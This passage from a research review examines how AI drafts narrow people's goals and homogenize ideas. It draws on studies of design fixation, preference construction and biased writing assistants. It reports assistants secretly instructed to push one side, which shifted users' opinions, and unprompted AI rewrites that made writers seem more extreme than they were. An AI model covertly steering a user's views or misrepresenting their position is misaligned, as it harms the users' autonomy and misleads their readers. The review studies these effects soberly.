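Personas worked much better. A persona is a description of someone whose point of view the model should take. Deng and colleagues drew theirs at random from a public collection that includes a retired politician and an award-winning ink chemist. With a different persona in each conversation, GPT-4o's ideas covered as many combinations as people's did. But the model became more fixated within each conversation, as the lower rates in the table show, because it kept proposing products for the same character.

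Chain-of-thought prompting, by contrast, increased the number of new categories per idea in all three models. With this method, the model wrote ten short titles, revised them to be bolder and more distinct from one another, and then described the products. Together, chain-of-thought prompting and personas produced a more varied set of ideas than people did, with 240 combinations from 83 conversations compared with 196 from 83 people.

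A similar procedure made no difference to people, whose rate went from 1.02 to 1.04. Deng and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to leave a line of thought even when told to, which fits the older experiments in which asking for different ideas did not reduce copying. But the model had to make its ideas differ from one another, while people had to make each idea as different as possible from its own first version. Someone could follow that second instruction perfectly and still end up with ten new ideas that are as similar to one another as the old ones were.

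Something similar happened when Terwiesch and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make 100 ideas bolder, one by one. Diversity fell to 0.58, partly because GPT-4o had added a scent to many of the bolder products. So it is still unclear whether people would benefit from the instruction that helped the models.

### Older and newer models

The three experiments that gave people AI-generated ideas all used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are now several generations old. Evidence on whether newer models produce more varied output is mixed.

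Terwiesch and colleagues compared models released up to February 2025. The original GPT-4 scored 0.59 for diversity, while GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.0 Pro and DeepSeek R1 each scored about 0.75, close to the students' 0.77. Newer models did not always score higher. The January 2025 model o3-mini scored only 0.50 and repeatedly suggested desk organizers. A mixture of ideas from four companies' models scored 0.76, statistically indistinguishable from the students' score. People who use different assistants may therefore converge less than people who all use the same one.

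Deng and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026 and found that its first ideas were much more alike than GPT-4o's. They suspect that newer training methods, which reward reliability and following instructions, push models towards a single preferred answer. The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to, because Terwiesch and colleagues asked the models for a hundred ideas at a time. A newer model could give a more varied list of a hundred products and still put the same one first for everybody. Deng and colleagues' result is more relevant to people who take the first draft they get, and it suggests that the problem has become worse.

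People may also use these drafts differently now. A better model might follow a detailed request more closely, so users who explain what is special about their garden would get more distinctive posters. It might also produce drafts so good that fewer people change them. Only a new experiment with people could show which effect is larger.

### From a similar group to one fixated person

When researchers randomly assign people to use AI and their ideas become more alike, the AI has changed what at least some of them produce. But it is much harder to tell what happened to any one person. A hundred volunteers might submit open-day posters because they saw one and could think of nothing else, because they were in a hurry and took the first draft, or because they considered ten alternatives and thought the open day was best. The posters would be the same in each case, but only the first is fixation.

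Variety across a group can also hide fixation in its members. The ten gardeners each stick to a favorite, but their posters look diverse together because their favorites differ.

Doshi and Hauser came closer to measuring an effect on individuals by comparing each story with an AI idea. This was the first idea the writer had received from the AI or, for those who hadn't used it, a random AI idea on the same topic. The similarity was about 83 out of 100 for unaided writers and 4 points higher for writers who could get AI ideas. Doshi and Hauser conclude that writers with access to AI ideas anchored on them to some extent.

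This is reasonable evidence of copying, the first of the four claims, but the writers might also have picked up a general style or type of plot that GPT-4 tends to produce. As with the avatar sketches, one could distinguish copying from this broader influence by comparing each story with the idea its writer saw and with an idea someone else saw. This would work badly if GPT-4 gave everyone nearly the same idea.

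One story per writer isn't enough to tell how widely each writer searched for ideas, and Lee and Chung's participants also submitted only one idea each. Anderson and colleagues collected several ideas from each person and found homogenization across ChatGPT users, but no measurable narrowing in the range of each person's ideas. That is only one experiment, though.

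## When a draft reveals a goal and when it replaces one

The same draft can help someone find her goal or lead her away from it. When the garden volunteer looks at the sunflowers on the open-day poster, she might realize that the garden has plenty of visitors but nobody to water it in August, which she hadn't worked out when she typed her request. But she might also see nothing wrong with the poster and start correcting the date.

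### The case for early drafts

Donald Schön studied how professionals work. In *Reflective Conversation with Materials* (Schön and Bennett, 1996), an interview, he explains that a designer rarely has the whole design in her head at the start. She makes a move, such as sketching a building on a slope, and the result may surprise her, which Schön calls "backtalk". Sometimes she then rethinks the whole project and changes her goal as well as her method.

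His example from business is Scotch Tape, which 3M first sold for mending books. Customers also used it to wrap packages, hang posters and set their hair, and 3M went on to make special tapes for hair, splints and roads. The company probably couldn't have discovered all these uses by asking people what they wanted before they had any tape to try.

Goals can also change within a single session. Dorst and Cross (2001), in *Creativity in the design process*, asked nine experienced industrial designers to think aloud while spending two and a half hours designing a litter system for a Dutch train. After 26 minutes, one of them thought of replacing the bins with a hole in the floor. He then learned that the train's toilets already worked this way and emptied onto the rails. This shocked him, so he made changing that a goal too, and began designing a container that would suck in and compress all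 the litter. Five judges gave his design the highest score for creativity and the second-highest overall.

Dorst and Cross describe this process as the co-evolution of problem and solution. An idea for a solution changes how the designer sees the problem, which suggests new solutions, and this continues until the problem and solution fit each other. *Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design* reports that such episodes occurred regularly in a design team's work, often at the team leader's prompting. However, *The Evolution of "Co-evolution" (Part I)*, a review, finds that researchers use the term "co-evolution" for several distinct concepts, so evidence of it doesn't always mean that somebody's goal changed.

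Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose using AI drafts in a similar way in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*. They asked 16 experienced AI users at their own company to write instructions for a project lasting several months, once for a human colleague and once for an AI. The instructions for the AI were about twice as long, partly because participants expected the AI to take them literally and rush ahead. But participants also said that people often don't know clearly what they want at the start.

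Petridis and colleagues therefore suggest that an AI should produce a rough draft before it starts the full job. For a literature review, a list of themes would let the user check the scope, and one finished paragraph would let her check the depth and tone. She could recognize what she wants without having to describe it in advance.

They have not built or tested this. Their participants also asked for something slightly different, an AI that would question their assumptions and help them write the instructions. The kind of draft also matters. A list of possible purposes for the poster would probably remind the volunteer about the missing helpers, but a finished open-day poster mainly prompts her to judge how it looks. In *Protosampling*, Guo, Fitzmaurice and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that prototypes are useful because they are incomplete and answer a specific question. They also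 mention an animation lasting only seconds that took more than 600 AI generations. Someone who generates one poster and corrects the date is not exploring in this way.

An AI draft also differs from the sketches Schön had in mind because the designer made those sketches herself. Schön describes two programs for engineering students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In one, students drew a structure such as a bridge, put a load on it and tried to understand why it bent in ways they hadn't expected. The other was an automated tutor, which bored them, and they found ways to make it give them their homework answers. The bridges surprised the students because they had expectations about how a bridge would behave. A volunteer who hasn't thought about what her poster is for has fewer expectations, so a draft is less likely to surprise her.

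### Preferences that people construct as they choose

The case for early drafts assumes that people can recognize what they want when they see it. But people may also work out what they want only when asked, and their answer can depend on how they are asked. Simon and colleagues (2008) repeat a comparison from earlier research, that forming a preference is more like architecture than archaeology, in that people build their preferences more than they uncover them.

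Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews the best-known evidence, which began with experiments he ran with Sarah Lichtenstein. In one, on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, gamblers chose between two bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. In a typical pair, the safe bet had an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The long shot had a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. On average, the two bets pay the same:

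safe bet = (11 × 12 − 1 × 24) ÷ 12 = 9 chips

long shot = (2 × 79 − 10 × 5) ÷ 12 = 9 chips

The gamblers chose each bet about equally often. But 87% of those who chose the safe bet then put a higher price on the long shot. Slovic's explanation is that people anchor on the amount they could win when they set a price, but give more weight to the odds when they choose. Neither the choice nor the price can be singled out as the true preference.

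The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed experiments to discredit the evidence for these reversals, but their results confirmed it. Researchers eventually eliminated the reversals in markets where people made the decisions repeatedly, got feedback and lost a lot of money when their choices were inconsistent. A volunteer making one poster doesn't have that practice, feedback or financial penalty before she prints it.

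If the form of a question can change what people prefer, the first option they see plausibly can too. The volunteer has to think about the garden if she is asked what the poster should achieve, but she is more likely to think about colors and dates if she is given a finished poster to edit. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people also come to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. So the people who most need a draft to find out what they want may also be the most easily misled by it.

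Applying the casino experiment to AI drafts is an inference, because the experiment varied how people answered, not which option they saw first. It also used bets that were equally good on average, and some preferences are much harder to shift. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011), in *Preference change through choice*, illustrate this with a comedy sketch in which the Inquisition offers heretics "Cake or Death?" The volunteer's wish for the garden to survive is probably also hard to shift. Her view on whether an open day or a recruiting drive would help more is probably less firm, so a draft is more likely to change it.

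### Revealing, refining and constituting a goal

*The Boundaries of Automation* (July 2026) offers a way to describe these different effects. It calls the standard by which a person judges the work the "target" and distinguishes three ways that working with an AI can affect it.

| Effect on the target | Definition | The garden poster |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed | A standard the person already had becomes clear enough to use | She knew the garden needed helpers, and the open-day poster makes her say so |
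| Refined | The standard becomes more specific but keeps its direction | She wanted helpers, and now wants people who can take a weekly shift in August |
| Constituted | A standard forms, changes fundamentally or gives way to another | She wanted helpers, and now judges the poster by how many visitors it will attract |

A draft narrows a person's goals only if it replaces an aim they had or would have found without it. If the volunteer wanted "a poster" and would never have thought of a purpose for it, the draft gave her a goal without replacing one.

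It can be hard for the person herself to tell whether a draft revealed her goal or gave her a new one. *The Boundaries of Automation* warns that people may adopt a priority the AI introduced and later experience it as their own. Something similar happened without AI in Dorst and Cross's study, where all nine designers decided to collect newspapers separately from other litter and reported this as an original idea. So had 21 students with the same assignment in an earlier study. The information sheets mentioned that newspapers made up 40% of the bins' contents, that cleaners complained about collecting them and that the railway was thinking about recycling. The idea was sensible, but the designers did not realize how strongly the sheets pointed to it. So if the volunteer says that she wanted an open-day poster all along, this is weak evidence that she did.

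A target can also be stable without the person endorsing it, and she can like a poster while doubting its purpose.

### Endorsement on reflection

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave an influential account of what it means to endorse a desire. He argued that people also have desires about which of their desires should move them to act. An unwilling addict, for example, wants a drug but wishes that this desire did not govern what he does. On this account, the volunteer endorses promoting the open day if she wants to do it and, when she thinks about it, also wants that aim to guide her.

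One problem is that the draft may have influenced her reflection too. Gerald Dworkin, another philosopher, added a condition called procedural independence, which requires reflection to be free of influences, such as manipulation and deception, that undermine a person's ability to reflect. If the volunteer approves of the open day because an AI falsely told her that most gardens find their helpers that way, her approval is sincere but fails Dworkin's condition.

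Kanwal and Tran face the same problem in their mathematical outline of how AI should influence preferences. They require that a person, looking back, should not be too dissatisfied with what happened:

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is the whole history of the interaction, θ_T is the person's preferences at the end of it, D is her dissatisfaction with that history, and ε is the most dissatisfaction allowed. But the AI has helped to shape θ_T, so an assistant that persuaded the volunteer to love open days would easily pass this test.

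They therefore add a limit on influence, which compares her preferences with those she would have had under some baseline, such as minimal intervention:

distance(expected preferences with the AI, expected preferences under the baseline) ≤ δ

Change at any one time is limited to δ, and a separate limit applies to the total change over the whole interaction. Kanwal and Tran don't specify the distance measure, the baseline or the limits, so nobody can yet calculate a score. But the approach does show why it isn't enough to ask users whether they are satisfied.

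### Four questions for detecting goal narrowing

These ideas suggest four questions to ask about someone who has worked from an AI draft:

1. Would she have pursued another goal without the draft?
2. Would she prefer that goal after an informed comparison?
3. Did she notice the change?
4. How costly is it to go back?

Researchers can answer the first question with much confidence only by running an experiment, because they can't observe the same volunteer both with and without the draft. Suppose they randomly assign people to work with or without an open-day draft, and 60% of those without it make recruiting posters, compared with 25% of those with it. The draft then turned at least 35 in every 100 people away from recruiting. The number would be 40 if the draft also turned 5 people towards recruiting.

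The best evidence of whether a draft revealed or replaced a volunteer's goal is a note of her aims written before she saw the draft. But writing the note may itself help her form a goal or make her hold on to it, so an experiment should include some people who write down their aims first and some who don't.

For the second question, she needs to see an open-day poster and a recruiting poster that are equally finished. She also needs time to think and relevant facts, such as how many helpers signed up at the last open day. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) cites research in which asking people to reflect on trade-offs or other perspectives made their stated preferences more stable. Because of the casino results, it also makes sense to vary the order of the posters and ask in more than one way, such as which poster she would hang and how much each would help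 the garden. If her answers agree, there is good reason to trust them. Knowing that she kept the draft isn't enough to answer the question, because writers sometimes accept AI changes they object to.

The first two answers together determine what kind of case it is.

| | On reflection, she prefers another goal | On reflection, she prefers the draft's goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the draft, she would have pursued another goal** | Goal narrowing that she would reject | A changed goal that she would endorse |
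| **Without the draft, she would have pursued the same goal** | A better goal that she would have missed anyway | No change |

The AI harmed the volunteer only in the top-left case. In the bottom-left case, it could have helped and didn't, but she would have made the same mistake alone. AI output can also lead her to notice a requirement she had overlooked, and a test that measures only losses would miss this benefit.

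The third and fourth questions help show how serious a loss is. One designer in the train study gave up on inventing a new way to empty the bins, and later dropped the idea of building a bin into the seat "because of time pressure". The judges rated this designer's work best overall. The designer narrowed the task knowingly and could have widened it again. Cross notes that everyone involved in a design project may know that its goals can change. Someone asking an AI for a quick poster may not expect the goal to change, so she has less reason to check whether it has.

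Before the poster goes to the printer, going back to the original goal may take the volunteer only a minute. Once it is up all over town, going back means another print run, and by August it may be too late to find anyone to water the beds. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) includes the ability to reset one's goals in its account of what it means to be in control. But being able to reset a goal easily is of little use to someone who hasn't noticed that it changed.

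### The lack of a neutral starting point

The strongest objection to this test is that "without the draft" could describe several situations. People starting from a blank page tend to choose whatever comes to mind most easily, which might well be the open day the garden holds every June. A friend on the committee would have her own opinions. Even the informed comparison depends on who selects the posters and the facts. Kanwal and Tran accept that any design for an interaction makes some actions easier and others harder, so there is no neutral design to measure the AI's influence against.

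A comparison can still be useful without a neutral baseline. Kanwal and Tran let the baseline depend on the situation. In education, for example, it could be a human tutor. For the poster, researchers could compare the AI's draft with three baselines, which are a blank page, a conversation with a friend, and an assistant that asks about the poster's purpose before drafting. If people choose recruiting with all three but promote the open day after seeing the AI's draft, the lack of a neutral baseline hardly matters. If the baselines lead to different goals, researchers can still report how far the draft shifts people's goals from each one.

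If a person's answers keep changing with the order of the posters or the wording of the question, she may have no settled preference, and it would be better to keep both posters available than to declare one her real choice. *The Boundaries of Automation* distinguishes influence, which any suggestion has, from manipulation, which also undermines people's ability to recognize, question or redirect that influence. A note beside the poster explaining that it assumes an open day would make the draft's influence easier to question, but would not remove it.

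Several baselines don't help if they all miss the same thing. Nine designers and 21 students agreed about the newspapers because they all worked from the same information. If everyone on the garden committee thinks of the open day first, the blank page and the friend may both lead to it. The test would then show that the draft changed nothing, even though nobody had considered recruiting.

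## Experiments with AI-written drafts of people's opinions

Experiments on opinion writing can check whether a text written with AI still argues what its author meant, and whether she accepts the difference. Researchers can ask people what they think about the death penalty, then compare their answers with essays they wrote with AI. The same comparison is much harder for a poster, because few people write down what a poster is for before they ask an AI assistant to make one. An opinion isn't quite a goal, but someone who writes an opinion piece wants it to argue her own position, so a draft that argues a different one fails its most important requirement.

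### An assistant that takes sides

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, showed early on that a writing assistant can change both what people write and the opinions they later report. They asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a post in a mock Reddit discussion about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused for three quarters of a second. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue in favor of social media with half of these writers and against it with the other half. Writers could accept a suggestion word by word, ask for another or keep typing.

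Judges then labeled the opinion in each sentence. Among people who wrote alone, 28% of sentences argued that social media is good and 38% that it is bad. The favorable assistant made favorable sentences about twice as likely, and the critical assistant did the same for critical sentences. These figures come from a logistic regression, so they are presumably odds ratios, and doubling the odds would raise the share of favorable sentences from 28% to about 44%.

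Some of this was convenience, since paid participants can finish sooner by accepting the assistant's suggestions. The assistants shifted posts by 0.38 on a scale from −1 (all critical) to 1 (all favorable) among people who finished in under 160 seconds, and by 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. This comparison probably overstates the role of haste, because accepting suggestions also makes people finish faster. Most people also did much of their own writing, composing 63% of their sentences without help and taking only 11.5% entirely from the assistant.

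In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had used the favorable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Both shifts are small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. Even when the assistant's suggestions went against a writer's own view, only 30% of writers said they were unbalanced.

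Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for opinions beforehand, because stating a view might have committed people to it. They asked at the end what people had believed before the discussion. The assistants shifted these answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation. Because people were assigned to groups at random, the groups' earlier opinions should have been about the same, so the difference suggests that some people misremembered theirs. The effect is small, but it is another reason to be careful with people's later accounts of what they wanted.

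Several of the same researchers later ran two more experiments, with 2,582 participants, and this time measured some opinions in advance. Dolan (2026) describes the results in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In one experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who wrote with a biased assistant moved towards its positions, while those who wrote alone did not.

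In the other experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing. Suggestions in favor of testing shifted their opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Showing people a list of the AI's arguments before they started writing had a weaker effect, so the influence did not come only from the arguments. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions. They were not a random group, but people who reject every suggestion in favor of testing are presumably more likely to oppose it, which should hide a shift towards testing rather than create one.

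The experiments weren't designed to find out why this happens. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, or work out what they think by reading it back. The AI's arguments may also come to mind more easily than their own, which would resemble how an example blocks other ideas in memory.

Researchers instructed all these assistants to take one side, and nobody knows how long the changes in opinion lasted. The experiments show that AI text can change a person's view, but not how often an ordinary draft does. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, now uses AI only after writing down his own thoughts, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. A much larger project has since studied people who wrote down their own thoughts before using AI.

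### Editing the AI's version

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 2,939 writers in total. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each responded to three political propositions on subjects such as immigration and climate policy. For each, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words.

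Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the full paragraph. Nobody told these assistants to take a side. The writers had to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion. They then chose the version they would rather use to explain their opinion to someone.

Participants edited only 23% of the AI's paragraphs, and most edits were minor. They preferred the AI's version in 63% of cases and their own in 16%, and had no preference in the rest.

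A separate group of 10,017 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written any of them. The main comparison left out cases where writers preferred their own version, since those writers would be unlikely to use the AI's. On 100-point scales, writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident in the AI's version than in their own. They also seemed more optimistic, less angry, better educated and richer.

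Suppose the garden volunteer wants to tell her committee that an open day would probably bring in a few helpers. The AI might write that an open day is the best way to secure the garden's future. If she keeps that sentence because she agrees with the general idea, the committee will think she is much surer than she is.

AI changed readers' impressions of hesitant writers the most. Writers who had seemed among the least confident without AI gained 18.3 points in perceived confidence, while those who had seemed among the most confident gained 2.6. Readers therefore found the writers more alike in confidence and in most of the other qualities. This is also a form of homogenization, but it concerns how people come across rather than what they propose.

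Giving the AI the writer's full paragraph roughly halved the difference between its version and the writer's own, while giving it a list of reasons made almost no difference. Across 20 qualities rated on 100-point scales, ratings changed by an average of 10.5 points when the AI received only the agreement score and 10.2 when it received the reasons. When it received the full paragraph, the average change was 6.0 points when told to "improve" it and 4.8 when told to "rewrite" it. A short request for a first draft gives the AI even less information than a list of reasons.

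Röttger and colleagues compared the readers' ratings with what the writers reported about themselves, and found that readers judged the writers less accurately from the AI's versions. They checked this because the AI's version could have been the more faithful one. Many people express themselves badly, and a paragraph that makes someone seem more confident may correct a false impression.

### Unwanted changes and attempts to prevent them

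Röttger and colleagues also asked the writers how acceptable they would find various changes, on a scale from 0 to 100 where 50 is neutral.

| Change with AI | Size of the change | Writers' average tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| More informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| More relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| More extreme | +4.5 | 35.0 |

The biggest changes were mostly ones that writers welcomed. But most writers did not want AI to make their politics seem more extreme, and they generally disliked the idea of it changing their apparent opinions, emotions or background. They had still approved paragraphs that did all of this.

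Writers may not have known how the AI changed the way they came across, so Röttger and colleagues recruited another 669 and warned some of them, once before they edited the AI's paragraph and again before they chose a version. Depending on the group, the warning mentioned changes that people tend to dislike, such as seeming more extreme, changes they tend to like, such as seeming clearer, or both. None of the warnings reliably changed how often people edited the AI's paragraph or preferred it to their own. In the experiment on the death penalty and other issues, warning people that the assistant was biased had not protected their opinions from its influence either.

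However, these warnings told writers only that AI "tends to" make opinions seem more extreme, without pointing to a sentence where it had done so. A writer can believe the warning, reread her paragraph and see nothing wrong with it. A warning that showed her how readers placed each version on the same scale would be a fairer test.

In a third study, with 769 writers, the researchers tried to change the AI's paragraphs instead. This time the AI always worked from the list of reasons, and without any remedy it made people seem 7.4 points more extreme. The first remedy was a 113-word instruction that described the problem and told the AI to preserve the writer's position. With this instruction, the AI still made people seem 6.2 points more extreme, and the reduction from 7.4 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.08).

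The second remedy used reward models, which are models trained to score text. One predicted how readers would place an AI paragraph on the 100-point scale of agreement. The other predicted, from a person's list of reasons, how readers would place the paragraph she had written herself. The AI produced several candidate paragraphs, and the system chose the one with the lowest penalty:

δ = |predicted position of the candidate − 50| − |predicted position of the writer's own paragraph − 50|

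penalty = 0.688 × |δ| if δ is above 0, and 0.448 × |δ| otherwise

A positive δ means the candidate seems more extreme than the writer's own paragraph. The weights follow the shares of writers who objected to seeming more extreme and to seeming more moderate. Suppose readers would place the writer's own paragraph at 70 and three candidates at 82, 74 and 66. The candidates' values of δ are 12, 4 and −4, so their penalties are 8.3, 2.8 and 1.8, and the system chooses the one at 66. The candidate at 74 is just as close to the writer's position, but more writers objected to seeming more extreme than to seeming more moderate.

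This cut the increase in extremeness by more than half, to 3.4 points. But writers preferred the AI's version in only 49% of cases, down from 59%, and the chosen paragraphs lost about a quarter of the usual gains in clarity and confidence. Readers tend to see a paragraph that takes a strong position as clear and confident, so it was hard to make paragraphs less extreme without making them seem less clear and confident. A company that trains its assistant on what users prefer would therefore have little reason to adopt this remedy, even though it gives users more of what they say they want.

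### Whether the writers endorsed the changes

The writers in these studies came closer to reflective endorsement than participants in the design experiments did. They recorded a position before the AI wrote anything, and they could compare its paragraph with their own and change whatever they disliked. Some of them also knew how AI tends to alter opinions. These studies provide the closest evidence on the second of the four questions for detecting goal narrowing, which is whether a person would prefer her own aim after an informed comparison.

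Most of them chose the AI's version, but they were choosing between whole paragraphs. A writer who likes the clearer prose but not the stronger position can keep the prose and undo the change in position only if she notices it. A shift of 4.5 points is hard to see in a single paragraph. Writers may not be looking for it either, since in interviews for *Reactive Writers* (2026) some said they accepted suggestions as long as they didn't contradict what they had planned to say.

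The tolerance scores can't settle this because they measure tolerance of changes in general. Someone might object to seeming more extreme but still accept it in a paragraph that is much better in other ways. People's answers depended on which question they were asked, as they did with the casino bets.

The writers also had a practical reason to prefer the AI's version, which was more persuasive. In a further study, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with political propositions before and after reading a paragraph. The AI's versions moved them 1.4 points further than the writers' own versions did. The whole advantage came from paragraphs in which AI had greatly changed how the writer came across, so a writer who wants to persuade people could reasonably accept seeming a bit more extreme.

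In 52% of the cases where writers preferred the AI's version, or about a third of all cases, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. This is the most puzzling result, because readers judged the writers less accurately from the AI's versions. Some of these writers may well be right, since people can hold a firm view and express it weakly. But if this were the usual explanation, the AI's versions should have helped readers judge the writers more accurately.

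Alternatively, the AI's paragraph may have changed the writer's mind, as the biased suggestions did in the earlier experiments. It would then reflect her opinion better because her opinion had moved toward it. Asking people to rate their agreement again at the end would help distinguish these explanations, but Röttger and colleagues report no second rating.

These experiments didn't test first drafts, because writers saw the AI's paragraph only after working out a position, finding reasons for it and writing their own paragraph. The volunteer has done none of this when her poster appears, so she has less to compare it with and may be even more likely to accept a change she would object to. But the order could also have made the writers less careful. They had already said what they thought in one paragraph and may not have felt much need to fix another, particularly in a paid study where nothing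 depended on it.

Researchers could test this directly by showing half the writers the AI's paragraph before they write their own and the other half afterward. Everyone would rate their opinion at the start and again at the end, so the researchers could see whether an early draft changes people's opinions more than a late one.

### Leaving the argument to the AI

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) let some people use AI from the start. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five had no AI, and 55 could use a chat assistant running on GPT-4o-mini however they liked. Twenty-eight of the 55 generated less than 40% of their text with it, including 12 who refused to use it to generate any of their essay. The other 27 relied on it heavily.

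The share of essays that took neither side was 69% higher, in relative terms, among the heavy users than among people without AI. The heavy users found their essays less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with them as those who wrote without AI. People who used the assistant lightly, for instance to look something up or get advice, wrote essays much like those of people without it.

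The experiment doesn't establish Abdulhai and colleagues' conclusion that the AI's essays failed to convey what people thought. Access to the assistant was random, but participants chose how heavily to use it. Someone with no strong view about money and happiness has more reason to let an AI write the essay, and would be more likely to write a neutral one even without help. Comparing all 55 people who had access to the assistant with the 45 who did not would avoid this problem. The initial questionnaire asked about writing and AI but not about money and happiness, so the essays can't be compared with participants' earlier opinions.

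The two large studies seem to contradict each other, since AI made people's essays more neutral in one and their paragraphs more extreme in the other. The difference may be due to what people gave the AI. Röttger and colleagues always supplied at least a rating of the writer's agreement, so the AI had a position to argue. Someone who gives the AI only the question of whether money leads to happiness is likely to get a balanced discussion. If this is right, AI can make an opinion more extreme by overstating a position it was given, or more neutral by leaving out one it wasn't given. The open-day poster is an example of such an omission.

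Abdulhai and colleagues also looked for changes in the standards people apply at work. They took 9,000 papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, each with one human review and one that a detection tool classified as AI-generated. The human reviews were 58% more likely to list a lack of clarity as a weakness, while the AI-generated ones were 136% more likely to comment on whether others could reproduce the work. The reviewers who used AI may have judged papers by requirements they would not have chosen, or they may already have cared about different things than the other reviewers did. The comparison can't separate these explanations.

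### Revising a finished essay

Abdulhai and colleagues tested whether people who write their own essay and ask an AI only to revise it keep their argument. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT, and then revised after comments from an expert. The researchers gave three AI models the same first drafts and comments to compare the AI's revisions with each student's own.

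The researchers measured how far each revision moved an essay's embedding. The students' revisions moved essays short distances in many directions. The AI's revisions moved them farther, mostly in the same direction, into an area with no human essays. When told simply to revise the essay, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60%, whereas the students typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. Much of what the models cut was personal, such as first-person remarks and anecdotes.

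Embeddings reflect style as well as meaning, so a large shift doesn't prove that the argument changed. The examples are more convincing. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the disadvantages, so "perhaps" America was not ready for them. When told to revise the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. Its version still concluded that America was not ready, but it dropped the "perhaps", and the reason no longer supported the conclusion.

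Abdulhai and colleagues overstate their findings when they write that such changes persist even when people ask for minimal edits or grammar corrections. Their "minimal" instruction was to rewrite the essay at a similar length, not to make minimal edits. In many of the grammar-correction tests, the AI also had the expert's comments, some of which were about the content. With one set of embeddings, GPT-5-mini's grammar corrections shifted the essays by 0.042 with the comments and 0.013 without them.

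The instructions given to the model made a large difference. Measured with another set of embeddings, GPT-5-mini's grammar corrections shifted the essays only about a fifth as far as its "minimal" rewrites. A student who asks for grammar corrections will therefore usually get back an essay close to her own, though she still has to check that her conclusion follows from her reasons.

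## What interviews and chat logs show about who sets the goals

Experiments on opinion writing compare what people think before and after using AI, but they don't record how a writer's plan changes as she writes. Interviews and chat logs can provide some of that information. A writer can tell an interviewer what she meant to say before a suggestion appeared, and a chat log records the order in which she and the AI introduced ideas.

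### Writing by reacting

*Reactive Writers* uses both kinds of evidence. Bhat, Jakesch and Naaman worked on both this study and the earlier experiments with one-sided assistants, and the setups are similar. Nineteen people from the United States and Britain each wrote a short opinion about social media with a GPT-3 assistant, which offered either favorable or critical suggestions whenever they paused.

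Right after the session, each writer watched a replay of it with an interviewer, who paused it when a suggestion appeared and asked what the writer had been thinking and planning to write. This is more reliable than asking people to remember a whole session, though they may still invent reasons for what they did.

The researchers describe a three-step process they call reactive writing. In the first step, attention capture, a suggestion appears while the writer is still working out a thought, and the writer reads it instead of finishing. One trained writer resented this so much that they typed fast to keep suggestions from appearing.

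The writer then decided whether to keep the suggestion, mostly by asking whether she agreed with it ("agreement-governed inclusion"). This test was easy to pass, and some people accepted sentences they would not have written, either because the prose was good or because judging a sentence took less effort than composing one. One writer read the first few suggestions in full, came to trust them, and began accepting later ones without reading to the end.

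In the last step, "post-hoc personalization", writers adapted the text to their own voice and experience. One accepted two general sentences about how social media connects people, then added a personal story to explain why. Even a rejected suggestion could set the topic, since two writers wrote arguments against suggestions they disliked.

Most of the writers felt in control throughout because they could reject or change anything. One denied being influenced, pointing out that they had turned down some suggestions. Another saw in the replay that the text had moved away from a neutral starting position, but was "fine with it". The writers could indeed reject any suggestion, but they could only choose among the ideas the assistant showed them, and deleting a sentence about bullying wouldn't remind a writer of a friendship they had meant to write about.

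In two of the interviews, writers described ending up with text about harms of social media that they had not planned to mention. One had planned to concentrate on the benefits but accepted one critical suggestion after another from the assistant because they "weren't wrong". The other was glad of the help and said that misinformation and hate speech would never have come to mind without the suggestions. Only the writers' accounts of what they had wanted show that the assistant displaced the first writer's aim but helped the second discover new ideas.

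### Time and topics

The researchers also analyzed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, 462 of them without AI. On average, writers with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner (roughly 250 seconds instead of 269). The median writer took 25% of the text from the assistant and saved about 10% of the time.

Reading suggestions used up much of the time that people saved on typing. Suggestions were on the screen for about 110 seconds per session. If the assistant had responded to the pauses of people who wrote alone, its suggestions would have been on the screen for only 72 seconds. People probably spent the extra 40 seconds or so reading and judging the suggestions.

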